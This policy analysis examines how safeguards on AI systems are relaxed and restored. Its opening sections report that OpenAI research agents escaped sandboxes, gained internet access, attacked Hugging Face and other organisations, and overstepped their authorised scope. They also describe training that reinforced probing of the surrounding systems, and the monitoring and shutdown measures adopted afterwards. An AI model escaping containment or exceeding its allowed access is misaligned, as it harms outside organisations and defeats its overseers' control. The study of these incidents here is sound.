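- On 20 September a research model in training took advantage of a configuration error, gained limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.
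- On 28 September Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), reported that the company would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned.
- On 1 October it resumed training without internet access. It described the new environment on 23 October in OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*.
- On 18 November it published rules for research, for use inside the company and for public release, in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

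OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Four weeks earlier, the company had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date. In a simulation based on the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests. GPT-6 Astra never did, but its good result did not carry over to GPT-6.1. Customers had never used GPT-6.1, so OpenAI could hold it back without taking anything away from them. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* soon described safeguards in a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the decision seems to have stopped one version and not the whole product line.

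### The August rules and their replacements

After July, OpenAI reduced the connections through which models might reach the internet but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication, Business Standard reported. It also required monitoring wherever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. Later measures included an offline training environment, described in The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*, and Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs that OpenAI announced on 9 November, described in Raj's *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026). They also included an automatic stop, reported in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), and wider monitoring, reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

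| | August | October and November |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access in frontier training | Fewer connections | No live internet; agents work with stored web pages |
| Monitoring | Training and evaluation with tools for Sol-level models and above, and all use of Astra with tools | All internal use with tools, and most other use |
| Response to a serious alert | Staff pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | Work stops automatically if a model reaches the internet |
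| Permission to run | Case-by-case review of paused work | An approved safety case for every research job that involves agents |

In August OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting something worrying, and staff then had another 30 minutes to investigate. A dangerous run could therefore continue for about an hour even if everyone followed the rules. An hour is a long time for agents like those in July, one of which gave another a six-minute deadline.

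Control Room can stop a job from producing more output within 35 seconds of a person or monitoring system deciding to stop it. This does not include the time needed to notice the problem, so the figure is not directly comparable with the August hour. Control Room also blocks every request to a model if the system itself fails. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, this already applied to research on the most advanced models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days.

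A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Aviation and nuclear power use them. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI called them "an aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous for AI would be hard. Six weeks later, every research job that involved agents needed an approved safety case. OpenAI may have improved its safety cases quickly in those weeks, but more likely the approved ones still fall well short of what an aviation regulator would accept.

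The offline rule covers only training. Once a model is in use inside the company, employees can give it access to the wider internet, Slack, code and internal systems. IT之家 reports that OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment, system-level protections and real-time monitoring. OpenAI also intends to keep training offline only until it believes it has adequate safeguards.

### Was the first repair incomplete, or had the models outgrown it?

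The September escape came 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run. The model got out through a configuration error. That error and the connections OpenAI had kept after July suggest that ordinary security work was unfinished. Business Standard reported that when OpenAI set its own AI agents to attack its defences, they found vulnerabilities in almost every service that gave them limited internet access. OpenAI had restarted training with vulnerabilities that it could have found earlier by running the same tests.

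But only very capable attackers may have been able to find some of those holes. OpenAI used its strongest models for the tests, and they found previously unknown flaws. In one experiment, agents passed information between isolated environments with no network connection or shared writable files. On 1 September OpenAI had also concluded that Astra, with the right tools, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. A sandbox is such a system, so Astra may be able to escape from one that contains a weaker model.

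Both explanations can be true, because a flaw exists before any model can find it. Running an older model against the August defences would help separate them. If the older model also escaped, the repair was inadequate even for the models of that time. Incomplete repair seems the better explanation for the September escape, since the model needed a mistake in the settings and got only limited access. The later tests are better evidence that the models were outgrowing the defences.

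In November, OpenAI went further than either explanation, saying that the July incident had shown that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes's paraphrase. OpenAI had designed the July test on the assumption that isolation would be enough. If isolation alone is never enough, even a perfect repair of the sandbox would have restored the wrong safeguard, and extending monitoring to evaluations and training runs that had lacked it was the more important change.

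The September incident supports this view. In July the agents regained internet access 11 days before OpenAI's alert, and Hugging Face noticed the attack first. OpenAI told The Insider that its own monitor detected the September escape. The August measures had therefore restored detection better than containment. However, the evidence does not show how many smaller escapes the monitor missed, because its failures are harder to see than its successes.

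As AI models improve, regaining the protection a safeguard once gave can require much more than putting the old safeguard back. Medicare's old limits on telehealth would have much the same effect in 2028 as in 2019, but the sandbox of June 2026 would protect less against Astra than it did against an earlier model.

### A fast correction that came after the harm

This case supports the reply in section 1 better than most of the other cases do. OpenAI required monitoring of evaluations within 33 days of Hugging Face's disclosure, and within about four months its rules were stricter than any it had before the incident. The monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use, and OpenAI says the security work caused great cost and delays in its research. In a later call for common safety thresholds, described in РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму,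 якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, it said that the September pause had hurt it competitively.

Conditions also favoured restoring the safeguards, because OpenAI controlled the models, the sandboxes and the schedule, and no customer depended on the relaxed test settings. OpenAI could quarantine the weights of the research model that had led the attack.

But the 33 days leave out what happened before the breach became public. The August rules came 84 days after the first known internet access on 26 May. OpenAI could have acted on internal warnings in May and June, before any of its agents attacked Hugging Face. It made the correction after another company had been harmed, and the first version did not prevent a repeat. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed there had been no malicious intent, but that does not make the warnings less important.

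Training may also have carried a behaviour over into the model, as OpenAI saw with the goblins. During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them and searched for hidden files, and training reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to use similar techniques in July. If so, restoring the filters and monitors would not have removed a tendency in the model's weights. OpenAI has since changed its training to reward models for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible. GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to overstep its limits suggests that this kind of fault is hard to train out, although nobody has shown that the two models' tendencies have the same source.

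The November rules remain company policy, and OpenAI can relax them again if they become too expensive. OpenAI has called for common thresholds, arguing that developers should prove their safeguards are adequate before each new level of capability, so that careful companies don't lose out commercially. For now it has less reason to fear falling behind, since Anthropic also delayed a training run in November.

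### What outsiders have checked

Most of the evidence that the new measures work comes from OpenAI, which tested them partly by replaying past behaviour. In another case in 2026, OpenAI replayed situations in which a model had misbehaved during internal use. The new monitoring caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be of low severity. These results are encouraging, but a monitor may do well on faults its designers already know about, so replays do not show how it would handle a new kind of misbehaviour.

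METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, published a 91-page analysis of the July incident on 26 August. OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excluded the warnings in May, the days when agents were taking control of OpenAI's own cluster, and the repairs.

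Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that on 22 October, three weeks after OpenAI resumed training, the two groups said they had found several new vulnerabilities in its internal system. Reviews are meant to find flaws, and OpenAI can fix the ones it learns about. But the result fits the company's own warning that more capable models may keep finding weaknesses that its security teams have missed. OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so the problem went well beyond Hugging Face. In November, California sued the company, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

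The four assessors that OpenAI signed up in November have more time and better access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their assignments:

- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
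- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will also publish its findings.

Apollo's part is the most relevant to the July failure. A team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI and publish two reports, according to Mowshowitz. One claim it will check is that training did not reward models for subverting oversight. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

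Apollo's reports are unlikely to be complete before spring 2027. As ITPro describes the four assignments, none is mainly about testing the isolation, which failed in July and again in September. So the vulnerabilities that METR and Redwood found in October are the best outside evidence so far of how well the isolation works.

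## How to relax a safeguard so that it can be restored

OpenAI wrote most of its stricter rules for internal testing after its agents had already broken into Hugging Face. Most of the other companies and governments in these cases also relaxed a safeguard first and worked out how to restore it after something had gone wrong. Planning in advance how to restore a safeguard takes money and sometimes time, so it helps to estimate what the ability to undo a decision is worth.

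### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists first made this estimate for wild land. If a government leaves a valley alone this year, it can still build a dam there next year, but a flooded valley will not become wild again. When the government may learn more about the valley in the meantime, leaving it alone has an extra value that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits misses. Arrow and Fisher made this argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. The OECD defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the decision is irreversible and waiting brings new information. It does not depend on a dislike of risk.

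The same reasoning applies to a relaxed safeguard. Suppose relaxing it brings a benefit of 10 a month for 12 months, but there is a 20% chance that it also does harm of 100 a month, which the developer would discover after two months.

If nobody can undo the relaxation, the harmful case lasts all 12 months and causes a net harm of 12 × (100 − 10) = 1,080. The expected value is 0.8 × 120 − 0.2 × 1,080 = −120. If the developer can undo the relaxation completely after two months, the net harm is only 2 × (100 − 10) = 180, and the expected value is 0.8 × 120 − 0.2 × 180 = +60. Being able to undo the relaxation therefore raises the expected value by 180.

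Restoration is often partial. Let *q* be the fraction of the harm that continues for the remaining ten months, perhaps because copies circulate or a later model has picked up the trait. The expected value becomes

60 − 0.2 × 10 × 100*q* = 60 − 200*q*

so the relaxation is worth doing only while *q* is below 0.3.

The expected value also depends on how quickly the safeguard returns, and if that takes *d* months instead of two, the value is 96 − 18*d* − 20*q*(12 − *d*). At five months this is 6 − 140*q*, so the relaxation is worthwhile only if less than about 4% of the harm continues. If the developer found the harm after two months but took another seven to act, as long as the US military took to remove Claude, the expected value would be −66 even if no harm remained afterwards.

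The leftover harm can also outlast the benefit. With *q* at 0.1, the relaxation has produced a gain of 40 by the end of the year. If the leftover harm then continues, it removes an expected 2 a month and cancels the gain after 20 months. Downloaded weights could keep causing harm like this until better models replace them.

A company may calculate this differently because it doesn't bear all the harm. If it bears only 40%, even the irreversible relaxation looks worth +24 to the company, although it leaves society 120 worse off.

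### When to test first

The developer could also keep the safeguard for two more months and test the relaxed version privately. If the test reliably finds the harm, the developer loses two months of benefit but never exposes the public to it. Whether this is better depends on when the benefit arrives. In the emergency below, the total benefit is still 120, but most of it comes in the first two months.

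| Choice | Benefit of 10 a month | Emergency: 50 a month for two months, then 2 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Relax with no way back | −120 | −120 |
| Relax, and restore fully after two months if there is harm | 60 | 76 |
| Test privately for two months, then decide | 80 | 16 |

Without an emergency, it is best to test before relaxing a safeguard. In an emergency, waiting for tests loses most of the benefit, and it is better to relax the safeguard at once if the developer can restore it in practice. A minister who says there is no time to test may therefore be right, but this justifies relaxing a safeguard only if it can be restored.

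The term "option value" refers to two slightly different quantities. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examined how the 1974 idea of quasi-option value relates to Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's option value for business investment. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that quasi-option value measures what learning is worth once you have decided to wait, while the Dixit-Pindyck value measures the net gain from waiting.

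Suppose the chance of harm is 5%, the benefit is again 10 a month and nobody can undo the relaxation. Relaxing now is worth 60. Waiting two months without learning anything and then relaxing is worth 50, while waiting and testing is worth 95. The quasi-option value is 95 − 50 = 45 and the Dixit-Pindyck value is 95 − 60 = 35. The difference of 10 is the expected net benefit lost by waiting two months. Someone deciding whether to delay needs the smaller figure, because it accounts for that loss.

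All these numbers are invented, and for most AI relaxations nobody knows the chance of harm or how much of it would remain. Still, an official who had to write down estimates of *d* and *q* before signing would at least have to ask who could restore the safeguard and how long it would take.

### Legal routes to a temporary relaxation

Article 46 of the EU's AI Act lets a country's market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale there, approve a high-risk AI system early. The authority must first conclude that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, so the article relaxes the formal check but not the standard behind it. The article sets no maximum length for the approval. The authority must inform the European Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object. If the Commission finds the approval unjustified, the authority must withdraw it.

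In urgent cases the police and civil protection services can start using a system without approval and request it during or after the use. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard all the results. Few rules require people to undo so much of a relaxation's effects. But officers can't forget a result they have already acted on, and the article does not cover what should happen to anyone the police have stopped because of it.

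The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) revised the AI Act but left Article 46 unchanged. The postponed duties for high-risk systems begin on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Until then there is no compulsory assessment to skip, so Article 46 should have no recorded uses yet.

The postponement is itself a relaxation, and it will only partly end. If a company lawfully puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final compliance date, 2 August 2030. Companies therefore have 16 extra months to launch systems that can stay outside the main requirements indefinitely. They also have a reason to avoid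 redesigning those systems, even to make them safer.

The US military's exemption concerns autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires senior officials to approve most such weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Some defensive systems that operators supervise don't need these reviews. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive both reviews in cases of "urgent military need". The four officials who may request a waiver are the same four who would otherwise carry out the reviews.

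An urgent waiver leaves the directive's separate rules on testing and the law of war in force, but it removes the senior officials' check that the developers have followed them. That check would have covered the features that make a mistake easiest to correct. Before fielding, the officials would have verified that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour, and that operators have clear procedures for switching functions off.

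The directive sets no time limit for waivers, does not require them to be reported and does not say what happens to a weapon when its waiver ends. Congress has since added a reporting duty. According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws, the secretary must notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of each waiver, giving the reason, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. The notice must be unclassified but can have a classified annex.

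The law requires the notice to give a waiver's expected duration, but it doesn't limit that duration or clearly require another notice if the waiver runs longer. Because the law applies to waivers "under" the directive, the department could argue that it did not have to tell Congress if the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board waived the same reviews under its own powers. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes the notice as one in a series of attempts by Congress to see how the department applies the directive. An earlier law requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive, and another requires annual reports until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

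There is no public record of a waiver. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. The outlet noted that this could mean either that no weapon met the criteria or that those that did had received waivers. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the waiver a loophole that the department kept from the 2012 version of the directive.

Civilian agencies have a third route. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, requires federal agencies to take precautions with "high-impact" AI, such as testing before use, continued monitoring and human oversight. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a precaution for a particular system after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, and can revoke the waiver at any time. The memorandum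 does not cover national security systems.

| | EU AI Act, Article 46 | Directive 3000.09 | Memorandum M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A national regulator, sometimes after use has begun | The Deputy Secretary of Defense | The agency's own chief AI officer |
| Time limit | A limited period, with no maximum | None | No fixed end date, but the officer must reassess if conditions change |
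| Reporting | To the Commission and other member states | To Congress within 30 days, under the 2026 law | To the budget office, with a public summary |
| What someone must undo | Stop use and discard results if the regulator refuses approval after urgent use | Nothing specified | Stop use if the agency cannot meet the precautions that apply |

The EU's version is the strongest, mainly because a separate regulator decides and other governments can object. Under both American rules, the organisation that wants to use the system also decides whether to relax the precautions. The civilian memorandum is more open than the military directive, because outsiders can read a summary and ask why a waiver continues.

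None of the three texts states in advance what would end a waiver early, apart from a refusal or an objection. Another part of the revised AI Act offers a usable model. When the EU's AI Office settles a case by accepting a company's commitments, it can reopen the case if the facts change materially, or if the company breaks a commitment or supplied wrong information. A waiver could list the same grounds. Lutnick's power to reimpose his export order on Anthropic came with no such list.

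### How the FDA wound down its pandemic device policies

An end date does little good if everyone affected wants more time when it arrives, as the Medicare telehealth extensions show. The US Food and Drug Administration handled this better with medical devices. During the pandemic, it had let manufacturers sell many devices, including masks, remote monitors and some ventilators, without all the usual clearances. It published a draft plan for ending these policies in December 2021, more than 16 months before the federal public health emergency ended, and a final version in March 2023. The plan had three phases:

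1. From 11 May 2023, the day the emergency ended, the FDA expected manufacturers to report injuries and malfunctions in the usual way.
2. From 9 August it expected them to register with the agency and list their devices.
3. By 7 November a manufacturer that wanted to keep selling a device needed an application that the FDA had accepted for review. It could continue to sell while the FDA decided, and manufacturers without an application were to stop distributing.

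The whole transition took 180 days. The early phases also let the FDA learn which devices were failing and who was selling them before it ruled on the applications. Manufacturers had a reason to apply early because an accepted application kept their products on sale.

The FDA asked each applicant to plan for a refusal as well as an approval. The plan had to estimate how many devices were already in use and explain how the company would inform patients and hospitals. An application for a relaxed AI safeguard rarely includes anything similar, although a provider of a hosted model could usually count the users.

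The FDA generally did not recall devices that hospitals already had. For reusable life-supporting equipment such as ventilators, it recommended that manufacturers either bring the device up to its cleared version or give users labelling that explained its status. The rule could therefore return on schedule while some unreviewed devices stayed in use. The plan did not cover emergency use authorisations, which were based on a separate declaration, so the FDA promised 180 days' notice before ending those.

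A provider can change a hosted AI system for everyone in a day, but users may need 180 days to find substitutes and change their routines. A phased plan for withdrawing GPT-4o would have given users that time and shown OpenAI, before the deadline, who depended on the model.

### Measures against each of the four obstacles

Keeping the relaxed model on the provider's own computers avoids the problem that nobody can recall released weights. Toh and Jain list what users give up, including the ability to adapt a model to languages it serves poorly, reproducible research and independent audits. They would keep open weights for weaker systems and restrict only the most capable ones. They would also provisionally move a model up a risk tier once outsiders had shown that they could remove its safeguards. That rule would have to apply before release, since a stricter tier has no effect on copies already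 in circulation.

Hosting a model doesn't keep its safeguards restorable if someone steals the weights, and it offers less protection once another developer publishes a comparable model. Under the EU's new ban on undressing tools, providers must correct misuse that users report, but the regulation's preamble indicates that this duty can vary with how they distributed the system, including through open-source release. A provider that published its weights may therefore have to do less about misuse than one that still controls its model, even though its safeguards are harder to restore.

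Limiting the relaxation to vetted users reduces the pressure on rivals to copy it. If a developer loosens a filter for 200 laboratories and keeps it for everyone else, a competitor that keeps its own filter loses at most those customers. The developer can also monitor 200 users more easily than 200 million. Toh and Jain propose that as capability rises, access should require registration, verified identity, usage records and a way to revoke access.

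They add a scale of autonomy from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources, start other agents or change its own deployment. A government could use this scale to relax limits on what a model may answer while keeping limits on what it may do on its own. In an epidemic, for example, a laboratory may need frank answers about a virus but not an agent that orders materials.

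Vetting takes staff time and tends to favour large, established organisations. Vetted users can also share accounts or pass on answers, and Toh and Jain accept that tiered access does not eliminate misuse. Developers can decide quickly who qualifies, but without independent checks, while legislators have more authority but move slowly. Toh and Jain prefer an independent certifying body, which would have to be set up before an emergency. If a rival opens the same feature to everybody, the developer will again face pressure to do the same.

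One way to limit the carry-over from one model to the next is to save the model the day before the relaxation begins, along with its filters, standing instructions, reward settings and test results. Storing the weights is cheap, but keeping the old version ready to serve customers takes staff and computing. The main weakness is that after a year users may refuse to go back to a much less capable model. A saved version also helps only if it predates the fault, and the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored did not.

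The other is to keep data from the relaxed period separate from other training data. The developer would label each conversation and model answer with its date, the model that produced it and the rules then in force, and would keep it out of training until someone had reviewed it. This would have made the goblin metaphors much easier to trace. To check the data, the developer could train two small models, one with the data and one without, and compare them on prompts that resemble the relaxed conditions.

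Developers who use this method lose recent data, including users' feedback, which they value. The method also has gaps, since a review may miss traits that are not visible in the text. Users post model answers on the web, where the developer may later collect them unlabeled, and another company may meanwhile have trained on the relaxed model's outputs.

A customer depends less on one supplier if it has a tested substitute, which means paying for a second contract, certifying both systems and having staff practise the switch. The US military did much of this only after the order to remove Claude. The June memorandum on national security AI directs the department to prepare for rapid adoption of models from several suppliers, and Basumallik and colleagues note that officials had 120 days to update their buying procedures. But the department's common framework for assessing AI models, which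 Congress required in a separate law, is not due until June 2027, and the assessments of its major systems are not due until January 2028. The military may therefore have substitutes for more than a year before it has a common way to test them.

The later assessments cover only systems with at least 500 users a year, so a powerful model that a small team uses for targeting could fall outside them. Switching to a substitute also does not restore a safeguard that the substitute's supplier has dropped. Switching among the Pentagon's new suppliers, for example, would not bring back Anthropic's two restrictions. The customer would have to write the safeguard into the substitute's contract before the first supplier relaxes it.

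### A worked example for an epidemic

Suppose a new virus is spreading, and a hosted model refuses the detailed questions that public laboratories need to ask about it. The health ministry asks the developer to loosen the filter. The two sides could adapt the FDA's phases as follows:

1. Before the change, the developer saves the current version and records how often the filter stops a fixed set of dangerous requests. The ministry names the laboratories, and a regulator outside the ministry approves the change for 120 days. The regulator also publishes the reasons that would end it early.
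2. While the change is in force, the developer logs the laboratories' use, keeps their conversations out of training and sends the regulator a weekly sample.
3. On day 60, the ministry stops adding laboratories. Each existing one must say whether it will need access after the emergency, and why.
4. By day 90, a laboratory that wants to keep its access must apply under the ordinary rules. It keeps the looser filter while the regulator considers the application, but only for a further 60 days.
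5. On day 120, the old filter returns for everybody else without a new decision. The developer repeats the test from the first step and publishes both results.

The regulator can extend the whole arrangement, but only by approving a new one with fresh reasons. Ministers could still press it to do so every 120 days, as lobbyists have pressed Congress over telehealth. Here, though, the laboratories would have had to explain their needs by day 60, and the regulator would have evidence from the weekly samples.

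The two test results would show whether the filter works as well as before. If the virus research has produced a dangerous new method, the developer should add it to the test, since the old list of requests would not include it. The laboratories will keep the answers they have already received, so the number of laboratories on the list and what they may ask set a minimum for *q* that no end date can reduce.
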